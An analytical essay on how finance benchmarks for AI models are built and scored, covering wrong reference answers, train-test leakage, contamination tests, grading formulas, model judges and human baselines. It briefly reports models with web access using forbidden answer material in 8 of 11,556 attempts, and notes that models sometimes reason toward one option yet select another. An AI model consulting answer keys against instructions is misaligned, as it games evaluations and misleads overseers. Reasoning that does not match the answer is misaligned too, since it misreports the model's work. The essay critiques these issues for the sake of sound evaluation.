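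*FinChain* (2025) generates each question and its solution from a Python template for a situation such as compound interest or a deposit. Annotators decide whether the template is correct, label the kind of error and edit the code. One of the sample errors is multiplying the interest rate by the number of periods instead of dividing. At 6% a year with monthly compounding, dividing gives 0.5% a month and multiplying gives 72%. After a year, $1,000 would become about $670,000 instead of about $1,062. An error in a template affects every question generated from it, so correcting the template fixes them all.

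Explanations also help annotators identify why a model failed by giving them a correct solution to compare against. For XFinBench, annotators compared the full textbook solutions with GPT-4o's reasoning on 100 questions with images, and noted whether the model had trouble locating curves and their intersections or had misused a financial idea. In another exercise, the model received extra reference material, and annotators looked for its first wrong step and decided whether the material had caused it. For FinMR, the explanations also went into the feedback stored in the error database.

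Grading the reasoning itself is harder to do well. Das and colleagues had people grade models' written reasoning on six points, including the choice of formula and the consistency of the argument. Qwen3-VL-32B averaged 0.967 out of 1, but it chose the right option on only 77.8% of the English text questions and 68.3% of the English image questions. Either the graded questions were easier than the rest, or the graders approved of a lot of reasoning that ended in a wrong option. Das and colleagues also warn that models sometimes reason towards one option and then select another, so a model can get a good mark for its reasoning and still answer wrongly, or the reverse.

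Explanations could also be used for training, since a model that learns from worked solutions might pick up the method as well as the answer. FinVQA's questions come with explanations, and FIND is meant to encourage answers that are consistent with them. In the experiments, however, Das and colleagues trained the models only on the correct options and restricted the trained models to giving an option with no written reasoning.

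In their experiment, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 64.6% on English image questions when it could write out its reasoning and 58.2% when it could give only the option. In Marathi, the same restriction raised its score from 27.5% to 52.9%, apparently because its free-form answers often broke the required format or wandered. Training on answers alone then added almost nothing on these image questions, leaving the English score at 58.2% and bringing the Marathi score to 53.4%, but it helped much more on some of the text questions. The experiment didn't test training on the explanations.

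### Wrong reference answers

The best evidence on how often reference answers are wrong comes from text and table benchmarks. The group that built FinMMR checked four of them. Tang, E and colleagues (2025), in *FinanceReasoning*, report how many answers they corrected and how many questions they reworded to remove an ambiguity:

| Set | Questions | Answers corrected | Questions reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
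| CodeFinQA | 795 | 55 (6.92%) | 58 (7.30%) |
| CodeTAT-QA | 288 | 19 (6.60%) | 9 (3.13%) |
| FinCode | 47 | 6 (12.77%) | 1 (2.13%) |
| FinanceMath | 200 | 15 (7.50%) | 45 (22.50%) |

CodeFinQA and CodeTAT-QA are versions of FinQA and TAT-QA with programs as solutions. Across all four sets, 95 of 1,330 reference answers (7.1%) were wrong, even though experts had already annotated the sets. FinCode's error rate was higher, but it is based on six questions. FinanceMath, which depends most on specialist knowledge, had ambiguous wording in more than a fifth of the questions checked.

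Ambiguity is hard to remove completely. Tang and colleagues illustrate their benchmark with a question about a hedge fund that starts the year with $120 million and earns 35%. The fund charges a management fee of 2% of the year-end value and an incentive fee of 20% of the profit after that fee, with a "hurdle rate before incentive fee collection starts" of 5%. The profit is $42 million and the management fee is 2% of $162 million, or $3.24 million, which leaves $38.76 million. The reference solution subtracts the 5% hurdle, $6 million, and takes 20% of the remaining $32.76 million as the incentive fee, so the investors' net return is $32.21 million. But the question's wording fits a soft hurdle at least as well. With a soft hurdle, a manager who clears 5% takes the fee on the whole profit, so the incentive fee is 20% of $38.76 million and the net return is $31.01 million.

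*Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) reports a review of 100 wrong answers its system gave on FinQA, in which the question or the reference answer was at fault in 7% of cases. This is a share of the failures, whereas the 6.92% for CodeFinQA is a share of all questions. The review also counted some disputes over convention as logical errors by the model. In one, the model calculated a signed difference and the reference gave the size of the change without a sign. Counting such cases as ambiguous questions would raise the figure above 7%.

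Nobody has published a comparable audit of FinMR, MME-Finance or FinMME, with outsiders rechecking a large sample of answers. FinMMR includes 795 questions from CodeFinQA, the same number that Tang and colleagues audited, so it may well contain the corrected versions. Its new questions still have some faults, as the count of leased locations in Texas showed. Reading values off a chart adds a source of error that text benchmarks don't have, so there is no obvious reason to expect multimodal benchmarks to have fewer errors.

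### How wrong answers cap a score

If 6.92% of the reference answers are wrong, a solver that never makes a mistake scores 93.08%. For FinanceMath, the cap is 92.50%. Ambiguous questions lower it further. If the solver picks the intended reading half the time on the 22.5% of FinanceMath questions that needed rewording, it loses another 11.25 points and scores 81.25%.

For an ordinary model that never matches a wrong reference answer by luck, the recorded score is:

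recorded score = true accuracy × (1 − share of wrong reference answers)

When 7% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 83.7%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 74.4%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 9.3, which is rarely enough to change a ranking.

The effect on error analysis is much larger, and it grows as models improve. If 70 of 1,000 questions have wrong references, spread evenly, a model with a true accuracy of 70% has 349 recorded errors, and it was right in 49 of them, or 14%. A model with a true accuracy of 95% has about 117 recorded errors, and it was right in about 67 of them, or 57%, so most of its recorded errors are due to annotators' mistakes. When Chen and colleagues sorted 50 errors made by their 2021 system, they listed missing facts, gaps in financial knowledge and mistakes in calculation, but had no category for wrong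 references. This left out only a few cases because the system was weak, but it would leave out a large part of the explanation for errors recorded for the models of late 2026.

Tang and colleagues also tested two models before and after their corrections. On FinanceMath, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rose from 71.0% to 83.5%, while DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length, rose only from 58.5% to 59.5%. The corrections therefore widened the gap between the models from 12.5 to 24 points. On CodeFinQA the two models gained 24 and 27 points, but changing 113 of 795 questions can add at most 14.2 points, so the scoring or the prompts must have changed as well.

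A score above the cap is also suspect. Before the corrections, 740 of CodeFinQA's 795 reference answers were right, so a model that answered every question correctly would have scored about 93%. A model that scored 96% on that version would have matched 763 reference answers, at least 23 of them wrong. It could have matched the wrong ones only by repeating the annotators' mistakes, by luck, or by having seen the answers before.

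## Separating training questions from test questions

Benchmark builders publish training questions so that developers can adjust a model, choose examples for a prompt, or compare two sets of instructions without using the test questions. Without them, developers would practise on the test questions, the only ones available in the right format. Training questions also make methods easier to compare, because when two teams start from the same questions, a difference in their scores can't come from better private data.

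### FinMR's 640 test questions

FinMR has 2,560 training questions and 640 test questions. According to *Understanding Financial Reasoning in AI*, the team split the dataset by topic, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. All 15 topics appear in the test results, so presumably a fifth of each topic went into the test set, which readers can check using the published scores.

A model that answers n questions can only score a whole number divided by n. Llama 3.2, for example, scored 23.58% on credit risk, which is 25 out of 106. The benchmark has 170 credit risk questions, and a fifth of them would be 34, but 8 out of 34 is 23.53% and 9 out of 34 is 26.47%. A single score can fit several test sizes, but the results cover 12 models with two methods each, so a topic's size has to fit nearly all of 24 scores. The smallest sizes that do so add up to exactly 640:

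| Topic | Questions in FinMR | One fifth (rounded) | Test size that fits the scores | Llama 3.2's score (%) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 371 | 74 | 40 | 27.50 | 11 |
| Quantitative methods | 342 | 68 | 14 | 21.43 | 3 |
| Valuation and risk models | 318 | 64 | 52 | 23.08 | 12 |
| Financial markets and products | 297 | 59 | 23 | 39.13 | 9 |
| Financial reporting | 264 | 53 | 9 | 0.00 | 0 |
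| Portfolio management | 258 | 52 | 79 | 25.32 | 20 |
| Fixed income | 251 | 50 | 83 | 36.14 | 30 |
| Credit risk | 170 | 34 | 106 | 23.58 | 25 |
| Foundations of risk management | 169 | 34 | 16 | 18.75 | 3 |
| Economics | 156 | 31 | 11 | 9.09 | 1 |
| Operational risk | 131 | 26 | 13 | 7.69 | 1 |
| Derivatives | 126 | 25 | 9 | 11.11 | 1 |
| Market risk | 121 | 24 | 120 | 32.50 | 39 |
| Corporate finance | 119 | 24 | 42 | 35.71 | 15 |
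| Liquidity and treasury risk | 107 | 21 | 23 | 21.74 | 5 |
| Total | 3,200 | 640 | 640 | 27.34 | 175 |

Llama 3.2's correct answers add up to 175 out of 640, or 27.34%, which matches the overall score in the paper. If each topic had supplied a fifth of the questions, the same topic scores would give an overall score of about 23.0%. A few entries don't match any plausible topic size and look like typing errors. Three of Gemini 1.5 Pro's four rows also imply one or two extra fixed-income questions, as if the scoring had counted some questions twice.

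Only liquidity risk has close to a fifth of its questions in the test set. Financial reporting has nine test questions, but a fifth would be 53. Market risk has 120 test questions, which would leave one for training, but a fifth would be 24.

The simplest explanation is that the team drew the test set in some other way. The paper's benchmark comparison lists FinMR with 3,700 questions instead of 3,200, so the test set may also come from a different version of the data.

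Another possibility is that the benchmark has two sets of topic labels. GPT-4o suggested a topic for each question early in the process, and the team recorded the topic given by the source at the end. If they split the questions by one set of labels and reported scores by the other, the split could be as described and the sizes would still look wrong. A fifth of the largest topic's 371 questions is 74, and four topics have more test questions than that, so mixed-up column headings alone wouldn't explain the sizes.

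Mismatched topic labels are probably not the whole explanation, because the scores imply that the test set has 268 mathematical questions. A random fifth of the benchmark would contain about 210, and chance would seldom move that by more than about 20. For labelling to explain the difference, the labels for mathematics and expertise would have to be inconsistent too. A published list of the test questions with their topics would settle the matter, but without one nobody can be sure what a FinMR score on market risk covers.

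### Learning from stored mistakes

Deng and colleagues raised every model's score with error feedback learning, which used stored mistakes from the training questions. For each mistake, a model received the question, the faulty reasoning, the correct answer and the annotated explanation. It then wrote feedback that gave the corrected steps, compared them with the faulty ones and added a hint for similar questions. Each test prompt included the stored question most similar to the test question, along with its feedback.

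If the stored question is nearly a copy of the test question, the feedback gives away the answer. The method makes this problem worse because it stores only questions the model got wrong. A model that failed one copy would probably fail the other, so near-copies would help with the questions it would otherwise get wrong. GPT-4o got 178 of the 640 test questions wrong without feedback and 117 with it. Near-copies alone could explain this improvement if about a third of those 178 questions had one in the store.

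Exam material often contains duplicate questions. *FinExam-10K* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collected 13,715 questions with explanations from preparation material for the CFA and FRM exams. Removing duplicates left 10,345, about a quarter fewer, and cut the CFA Level I questions from 7,470 to 4,763. FinMR's questions came from a site where students upload exam papers, so two students could have uploaded the same one. The cleaning steps listed in the June paper don't include a search for duplicates.

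Questions can also overlap without being copies, because examiners often ask several questions about one company or fund. Suppose the case about the Wildcat Fund asked for Treynor's measure as well as Sharpe's. If the Treynor question were in the store and the Sharpe question in the test, the feedback would repeat the fund's 11% excess return and might well warn against confusing the two measures. If a random split gives each question an 80% chance of going into the training set, a test question that shares its case with three others will have at least one of them there 99% of the time (1 − 0.2³ = 0.992).

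To rule out this explanation, the team could search the store again for each test question, leaving out anything from the same paper or case and anything with nearly identical wording. Any remaining gain would come from the method. Retrieving a stored mistake at random would be another useful control, showing how much a model gains just from seeing a solved question in the expected format. This could matter for LLaVA-NEXT and Llama 3.2 Vision, which both often failed to give an option letter.

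If the training set really contained only one market risk question, few near-copies could exist for that topic. Scores on market risk rose by an average of 6.9 points across the 12 models, compared with 10.6 points for all questions. Near-copies would produce this pattern, but the doubt about the topic labels makes it weak evidence, and the 6.9-point gain would still need another explanation.

Retrieval worked much less well for Lin and colleagues, who gave models finance functions from a library that contained nothing from their benchmark. With these functions, DeepSeek-R1 corrected 505 of its wrong answers but got 538 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 1.27 points. The contrast fits the idea that FinMR's gains depended on stored questions that closely resembled the test questions, though the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

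Xue and colleagues chose a safer design for FAMMA. They collected 1,273 of DeepSeek-R1's correct solutions to the public questions in FAMMA-Basic, trained Qwen2.5 models on the reasoning, and tested them on LivePro, whose questions practitioners had written separately. The two smaller models improved modestly. The largest gained about 4 points on questions without arithmetic, but LivePro has only 57 of those, so the gain is about two questions. That difference is too small to support their conclusion that this training "largely" improves performance.

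### Choosing what to keep together

Assigning each question individually to the training or test set is the easiest method and the most likely to leak information between the sets. If all the questions from one case or exam paper go in the same set, no test question shares its background text with a training question. This makes the mix of topics less even, since one paper may be entirely about bonds.

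Of the 10,198 multiple-choice questions that Lin and colleagues collected, the 5,110 from sources labeled as mock or practice exams are public, and the other 5,088 are hidden. The public questions are 61% CFA Level I and 15% FRM, while the hidden ones are 33% CFA Level I and 35% FRM.

The 17 models tested averaged 4.58 points lower on the public half than on the hidden half. But a third of the public questions had become separated from a table or case they depended on, compared with 17% of the hidden ones. With those questions removed, the models averaged 2.21 points higher on the public half. All 17 models scored lower on the public half before the removal and higher after it. Contamination would raise scores on public questions, but so would an easier mix of questions, so a gap between public and hidden scores is weak evidence of contamination unless the two sets are otherwise alike. The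 ranking of the models was almost the same on both halves.

Questions about company reports should instead be split by company. FinQA keeps each report within a single set, but the same company can appear in both the training and test sets. Annual reports usually print the previous year's figures beside the current ones, as Harrow's table does. If Harrow's 2024 report is in the training set and its 2025 report is in the test set, a model may already have seen the $340 million cost of sales for 2024. A question about the change in costs then requires only one new number. Splitting by company prevents this and also keeps a model from getting used to the layout of a particular company's reports, although an analyst who follows a company for years has that advantage too.

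### Hidden answers

None of these splits helps if the test questions were already on the web before the benchmark existed. FinMR's questions came from a public site, so a model may have been trained on them along with the rest of the site. Setting 640 of them aside affects only developers who know about the benchmark and follow its rules.

New questions with hidden answers, such as the 103 in FAMMA-LivePro, offer more protection against test questions leaking into training data. But LivePro is less varied than its size suggests, because its questions in all three languages come from seven problem templates, according to Xue and colleagues. A model that can't handle one template misses about 15 questions on average. With so few questions, chance alone can also move a score by several points.

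GPT-o1 scores 88% on FAMMA-Basic and at most 60% on LivePro, partly because 54% of Basic's questions are multiple choice, compared with 15% of LivePro's. A model that knows 60% of the answers and otherwise picks one of four options at random would score 70% on multiple-choice questions, so guessing would add about 5 points on Basic and 1.5 on LivePro. That accounts for about 4 of the 28 points, though options can also help a model notice a mistake in its calculation. The difficulty labels don't explain the rest, because annotators rated 29% of LivePro's questions hard, compared with 40% of Basic's.

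Memorised answers may explain much of the remaining difference in scores, but practitioners may also write problems that models have not learned to solve from textbooks. To separate these effects, practitioners would have to write new questions on the same topics and in the same format as the old ones.

Hiding the answers also can't stop a determined developer from obtaining them, because the LivePro questions are public and an expert could answer all 103 in a few days. FinExam-10K keeps both the questions and the answers of its hidden half private and is scheduled for quarterly updates. But it comes from preparation material, and other copies of that material may be online. Lin and colleagues also avoided experiments in which models could use tools freely, partly because this might expose the hidden questions.

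### Testing for contamination

One way to detect contamination is to search the training text for the test questions. The method in *Infini-gram mini* (2025) cuts a question into overlapping 50-character pieces, starting a new piece at every word, and counts how many occur in a large collection of text. A question is "dirty" if at least 80% of its pieces occur there and "clean" if fewer than 20% do.

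This works for exact copies. An average FinMR question has 34 words, which makes about 26 pieces. Changing one number in the middle would stop about nine pieces from matching and move the question from "dirty" to the middle category, "suspicious". A paraphrase could pass as clean. For tasks that involve reading a passage, the method checks the passage instead of the question. This works poorly for financial reports, because a published report is probably in the collection even if the question about it is new.

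A second test hides one wrong option and asks the model to supply it. Nobody should be able to work out the exact wording of a wrong option, so a model that produces it has probably seen the question. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports results of this test on newly generated questions in corporate and personal finance and on existing benchmarks. It concludes that the new questions resist contamination better, though some contain a pattern that helps a model guess the next option.

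Such patterns are especially likely in finance, where wrong options often come from common mistakes. A model that has never seen the Wildcat Fund question could reach its 8.80% option by calculating Treynor's measure instead of Sharpe's. The test would then count the model's knowledge of a common error as memory of the question.

Researchers can also take away the evidence and check whether the model still answers correctly. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* applies this test to questions about company reports, and the team kept the questions private until publication. Accuracy across 20 models was 77.9% when the search had found sufficient passages and 12.0% on the 575 questions where it had not. Models that had memorised the answers should have lost much less accuracy. However, the task requires answers based only on the report, so a model following the instructions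 would not use a figure it remembered. The questions on which the search failed may also be harder. Grok 4 had the lowest accuracy on them, at 6.6%, and the four models tested last had the highest, at 20% to 29%. Those four had the latest training data, but they were also graded by a different version of the model judge.

The same study checks whether accuracy was higher on older reports, which have had more time to enter training data. Accuracy instead rose from 76.8% for 2021 to 77.4% for 2022 and 81.0% for 2023. This is weaker evidence against contamination than it seems, because most of the models came out in 2025 or 2026, when the reports for all three years were already public. *EDINET-Bench* (2025) ran a similar check with a task that asked models to detect accounting fraud in Japanese company filings, and scores were no lower for recent years. It also tested whether models could name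 the company, and concludes that contamination probably had little effect. It adds that only reports published after a model's training data ends could rule contamination out.

A model can also know the facts behind a question without having seen the question. *Profit Mirage* (2025) tested what models remember about past markets and found average accuracies of 85.37% on prices, 89.83% on which shares had done best or worst, 90.23% on trends and 92.94% on how the market had reacted to events. A model may therefore be able to answer a benchmark question about a candlestick chart from memory if the chart shows a well-known share's name and the dates. Writing a new question about the chart or hiding the answer doesn't help. FinDocMRE replaces dates with labels such as "Year 1", which reduces the risk as long as the figures don't identify the company.

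Some tests look for statistical signs of memorisation in a model's output, but a clean result may mean very little. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment on mathematics and science benchmarks. The researchers deliberately contaminated a model, trained it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and then applied several detectors. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, three of the detectors scored between 47 and 55 after the longest training. The paper concludes that the extra training hides the evidence, but those three had scored only 51 to 56 before it, so they had found little evidence to begin with. A fourth detector, which uses a reference for comparison, still scored 88 after the shortest training.

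### Questions newer than the model

The surest protection is to use questions that didn't exist when the developer collected the training data. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025) moved in this direction in *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, choosing 980 questions from mock exams dated 2024 and 2025 to match the current curriculum and reduce the risk of contamination. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 97.6% on Level I, and GPT-5 scored 94.3% on Level II. However, the Level I questions came from a 2024 practice pack and Gemini 3.0 Pro came out in November 2025, so the material, or discussions of it, had plenty of time to reach the web.

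*JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) uses 321 questions from the 2026 editions of six Japanese certification exams in accounting, tax, financial planning and banking. The exams took place between May and August, after the training cutoff of every tested model that reports one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 95.8% overall and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 93.6%. Both scored at least 96% on every exam except the one for tax accountants. The strongest models can therefore pass professional exams without having memorised the answers, but these results don't measure how much memorisation contributed to scores on older exams. Testing the same models on earlier editions would help to measure that.

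Dates are not a perfect safeguard either. Sugiura and colleagues note that most developers report no cutoff date, that the reported dates come from the developers themselves, and that later stages of training may use newer data. Answers also appear online soon after an exam. When the team gave models web access, it instructed them not to consult answer keys and used a model to check every attempt. The check found that 8 of 11,556 attempts with one of the tool setups had used answer material, and those attempts scored zero.

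New exams also keep the format of old ones, so a model can still benefit from practice on past papers, as human candidates do. This is a minor objection for a test of knowledge. Updating the benchmark takes fairly little work, because a coding agent converts each exam into questions and a person then checks them in about two hours. But only 12 of the 321 questions include an image, so the results are weak evidence of whether models can read charts they have never seen.

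## Scoring answers and comparing models with human experts

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 79% on one kind of FinDocMRE question and 38% on another. Part of that gap comes from the scoring rules, which differ between question formats and between benchmarks.

### Options and guessing

When a question has four options and one right answer, a model that picks at random gets about 25%. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is:

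score = k + (1 − k) ÷ 4

By this formula, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 75.94% on FinMR corresponds to knowing about 68% of the answers, and Llama 3.2's score of 27.34% corresponds to knowing about 3%. The correction is rough because a model that doesn't know the answer can often rule out an option or two.

LLaVA-NeXT's 16.72% on the same test is below what random guessing would score, because responses without an option letter count as wrong. A model would score 16.7% if it guessed at random and failed to give a letter a third of the time, or if it knew more but left out more answers. *FinDocMRE* also counts an answer as wrong if the report exceeds the model's input limit or a safety filter blocks the response. Its developers excluded the GLM and DeepSeek-VL models because their filters refused too many financial documents. Counting missing answers as wrong makes sense for a firm choosing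 a tool, but it makes the score a less useful measure of financial knowledge.

FinDocMRE questions can have several right options, and an answer gets credit only if it selects exactly the right set. This makes guessing much harder. With four options there are 15 possible sets, so a random choice succeeds about 7% of the time. A model that judges each option correctly 87% of the time gets the whole set right 57% of the time (0.87⁴), close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 58.05%.

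*FinMME* gives partial credit instead and subtracts marks for wrong selections:

question score = right selections ÷ number of options − wrong selections ÷ all selections

A negative result counts as zero. Suppose the options are A to D, and A and B are right:

| Selection | FinDocMRE's rule | FinMME's formula |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 2/4 − 0/2 = 0.50 |
| A | 0 | 1/4 − 0/1 = 0.25 |
| A, B, C | 0 | 2/4 − 1/3 = 0.17 |
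| A, C | 0 | 1/4 − 1/2, so 0 |
| A, B, C, D | 0 | 2/4 − 2/4 = 0 |

Under this formula, a perfect answer scores only 0.50 because the first term divides by the total number of options. Dividing by the number of correct options would raise that score to 1, but a model that selected every option would then score 0.50.

### FinScore

FinMME's headline measure, FinScore, lowers a model's score for what the paper calls hallucination, meaning invented content. It first averages the question scores within each financial domain and then averages the domains, so a small domain counts as much as a large one. It then applies a penalty:

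FinScore = domain average × (1 − average share of selections that are wrong)

Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 of 100 single-answer questions. If it guesses the other 40 and gets 10 right, its accuracy is 70%, but 30% of its selections are wrong, so its FinScore is 70 × 0.7 = 49. If it leaves the 40 blank, and blanks carry no penalty, its accuracy falls to 60% and its FinScore rises to 60. FinScore's penalty for guessing suits a field where a confident wrong figure can do more harm than no figure. But the formula doesn't distinguish invented figures from other errors, so misreading a bar lowers the score as much as making up a number.

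Qwen2.5-VL-72B has the highest FinScore, 20.87, followed by Gemini 2.0 Flash with 20.10. GPT-4o has 15.34. These figures are lower than the published formula allows. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's scores in the 16 domains that *FinMME* lists average 55.35, so a FinScore of 20.87 would require 62% of its selections to be wrong. But it chose the wrong option on only 35% of the questions with one right option, and its average score over all questions was about 56%. A question's score can't exceed one minus its share of wrong selections, so that share averages at most 44%, and the FinScore should be at least 31. *FinMME* must have used a harsher calculation than the formula it published.

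The published FinScores are therefore safer to use for ranking models than to read as percentages. The order mostly matches that of the plain averages. One exception is GPT-4o, which ranks above ByteDance's Doubao-1.5V Pro despite a slightly lower average.

### Exact numbers and estimates

*FinDocMRE* requires an exact match for printed figures but allows a 5% margin for estimates. An estimate is right if:

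|answer − reference| ÷ |reference| ≤ 0.05

An answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the reference value. If the reference is 42.5%, answers from about 40.4% to 44.6% are correct. Because the margin is relative, not a fixed five percentage points, it shrinks with the reference. For a growth rate of 2%, only answers from 1.9% to 2.1% count, and for a reference of zero, only zero counts. If a question asks for the difference between two bars that the reference treats as equal, a model that reads them as 100 and 101 gets no credit, although each reading is off by at most 1%. Basing the margin on the chart's axis, for example half the gridline spacing, would score such readings more consistently.

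A model has almost no chance of guessing an exact number, so scores on numerical and multiple-choice questions aren't directly comparable. Qwen3-Max scored 49.96% on multiple-choice questions with one right answer and 3.45% on questions that required an exact number. Correcting for guessing lowers the first score to about 33%, so guessing explains less than half of the gap. The correction doesn't account for the fact that options also help models notice their mistakes.

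### Models as judges

Free-text answers need a grader that can recognise a correct answer in different words. FinDocMRE uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Qwen3-Max as judges. Each gives a whole-number score for correctness, completeness and logic, and the benchmark averages the three scores.

In *FinDocMRE*, two financial researchers checked the judges by marking five models' answers to 250 of the questions. The judges ranked the models in the same order as the researchers but gave higher marks, especially to the weaker models. GPT-5 got 4.34 from the judges and 4.11 from the researchers, while Qwen3-VL-30B got 3.77 and 3.19. The gap between these two models was therefore 0.57 in the judges' marks and 0.92 in the researchers'.

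Averaging the marks of three judges doesn't correct for their leniency, because all three were lenient in the same way. Their average marks for any one model were within 0.04 of each other. The judges showed no sign of favouring models from their own developers. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a lower mark than the other two judges did.

Gan and colleagues compared GPT-4o's marks with those of human experts answer by answer, a stricter check than comparing averages. Three experts marked 100 MME-Finance answers from one model, MiniCPM 2.6. The team used the mark that at least two experts agreed on, or the mean if none agreed. GPT-4o, which was shown the image, gave marks that differed from the experts' by 0.84 on average. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of marks was 0.74, on a scale where 1 means they rank the answers identically and about 0 means their rankings are unrelated.

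GPT-4o's marks were much closer to the experts' on objective questions, with an average difference of 0.57 and a correlation of 0.84, than on subjective ones, where the figures were 1.23 and 0.52. A difference of 1.23 marks is about 25 points on a scale of 100. Such errors partly cancel out over many questions, but MME-Finance has only 53 questions on investment advice. With GPT-4o as the judge, GPT-4o led the next-best model on those questions by about 4 points, which is too little to mean much. Qwen2-VL-72B did nearly as well as GPT-4o as a judge, with a correlation of 0.68, but the marks of CogVLM2, a smaller multimodal model, had almost no relation to the experts'.

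Judges are more reliable when they only have to decide whether an answer is right or wrong. People checked 30% of the verdicts from *UniFinEval*'s judge, Qwen-Max, and found an error rate below 1%. *Code-Interactive Visual Reasoning for Financial Candlestick Understanding* (2026) reports an audit of GPT-5.6 as a judge of grounding, meaning whether answers rest on the right evidence in the chart. For each of six models, GPT-5.6 agreed with human annotators on 96% or 98% of 50 records, nearly as often as the annotators agreed with each other. With a sample this small, agreement on 48 of 50 records is consistent with a true rate from 86.5% to 98.9%.

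### One score from five formats

FinDocMRE multiplies the free-text mark by 20 to put it on a scale of 100, and then takes the simple average of the five formats. For Gemini 3.1 Pro:

(79.12 + 58.05 + 63.20 + 37.82 + 82.4) ÷ 5 = 64.12

These are the scores in *FinDocMRE* of the two strongest models and of two financial analysts who took the same test:

| Format | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Analysts |
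|---|---|---|---|
| One right option | 79.12 | 76.04 | 88.37 |
| Several right options | 58.05 | 56.71 | 76.04 |
| Exact number | 63.20 | 57.17 | 85.03 |
| Estimated number | 37.82 | 31.21 | 62.59 |
| Free text | 82.4 | 88.2 | 85.0 |
| Overall | 64.12 | 61.87 | 79.41 |

The overall score mixes two kinds of measurement. The first four rows are shares of questions answered correctly, but the free-text score of 82.4 is an average mark that includes partial credit. Partial credit helps weak models most. Qwen3-Max, for example, gets 14.0 of its 32.6 overall points from free text. Without the free-text row, Gemini's average falls to 59.5 and the analysts' to 78.0, so the gap grows from 15 points to more than 18.

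The weighting also affects the paper's headline finding that no model scored above 65. If each format counted in proportion to its number of questions, Gemini would score 65.9. Because neither weighting is wrong, the 65-point threshold has little significance.

### How precise a score is

A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the questions that its builders could have asked, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n questions, the standard error of its score is:

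standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

About 95% of samples of test questions give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy. On FinMR's 640 test questions, this margin is about 4 percentage points either way for a model at 50% and about 3 for one at 82%.

The two best scores in *Understanding Financial Reasoning in AI* are 82.06% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 81.72% for GPT-4o, both with error feedback. The gap is about two questions, which is too small to show which model is better.

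Without error feedback, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 486 of the 640 questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 462, a gap of 3.75 points. If the models had taken separate tests of that length, the gap would have to be about 4.8 points to be convincing. Because they answered the same questions, a sharper comparison counts only those that one model got right and the other got wrong. If there were 100 such questions, the split would be 62 to 38, and two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven only about one time in fifty. If there were 200, the split would be 112 to 88, which would happen about one time in ten. The actual number can't be worked out from the published totals without each model's individual answers.

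Scores on single topics are much less precise. On FinMR's nine derivatives questions, each answer is worth 11 percentage points. The formula also gives a misleading standard error of zero for Gemini's perfect score on that topic, since a model with a true accuracy of 80% would get all nine right 13% of the time.

Running a model repeatedly on the same questions shows how consistent it is, but not how much its score would change with other questions. *FinMME* reports that the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores over five runs was less than one point, and treats this as evidence that the benchmark is reliable. However, GPT-4o's score of 42% on the roughly 145 fixed-income questions has a sampling error of 8 points either way.

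The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, which makes it too optimistic for benchmarks that ask several questions about one document. FinDocMRE has about four questions per report. A model that can't read a report's charts may fail all four, so the benchmark's 12,207 questions carry less information than 12,207 independent questions would.

### Human baselines

A human baseline, the score of human experts on the same questions, shows how much a model could realistically improve. On estimates, the analysts scored 62.59%, so a model's score of 37.82% is better judged against that figure than against 100%.

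*FinDocMRE* reports the average score of two analysts from securities firms who completed the benchmark with the same input as the models. At five minutes a question, each analyst would have needed about 1,000 hours. The analysts beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 9 points on questions with one right option, 22 on exact numbers and 25 on estimates.

On free text, the analysts averaged 4.25 out of 5, below GPT-5.4 (4.41) and GPT-5 (4.33). This is weak evidence that the models write better analysis. Model judges marked the answers, and when human researchers checked the marks for five models, the judges had been more lenient than the researchers towards every model, by more than GPT-5.4's 0.16-mark lead. The check included no answers written by people, so it doesn't show whether the judges treat an analyst's short note as fairly as a model's longer answer. The comparison would be fairer if financial researchers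 marked both sets of answers without knowing who wrote them.

For FinMR, two instructors who teach for the professional certificates answered 200 questions and scored 91% and 86%. Sampling error on 200 questions is at least 4 points either way, so the lower score isn't clearly above the 82% that Gemini 1.5 Pro reached with error feedback. Instructors are also unusually strong candidates for this test because they know which version of a formula the syllabus expects. A practising analyst who last studied the syllabus ten years ago might score lower without being worse at the job.

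Across the five kinds of task in *UniFinEval*, experts averaged 91.3% and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 73.8%. The gap was 14 points on auditing financial statements, where the experts scored 97.5%, and 24 points on asset allocation, where they scored 85.2% and Gemini scored 61.1%. The difference between these tasks is more informative than the exact size of the gap, which depends on who the experts were. Ten finance specialists wrote and cross-checked the questions, and they would make a poor baseline because they had already seen many of the answers.

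*Fin-RATE* (2026), a text benchmark on American company filings, has an expert baseline for all 7,500 of its questions. Experts correctly answered 85.88% of questions about changes over time, 82.68% of questions comparing companies, and 92.40% of questions in the third task. The paper uses these scores to argue that ambiguous or unanswerable questions don't dominate the benchmark. This is a good use of a human baseline, but it doesn't show whether the 17% of comparison questions that experts missed were too hard for them or had faulty reference answers.

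### Time, tools and training

The "human experts" in these comparisons have very different qualifications and work under different conditions. The annotators for *XFinBench* had completed relevant finance courses and were close to finishing master's degrees in finance. Its human test was closed-book, and people can score much lower on closed-book tests than they would at work. The two CFA holders tested on *FinanceMath* scored 19 points higher when they could look things up, so a model could beat their closed-book score and still fall short of their open-book score.

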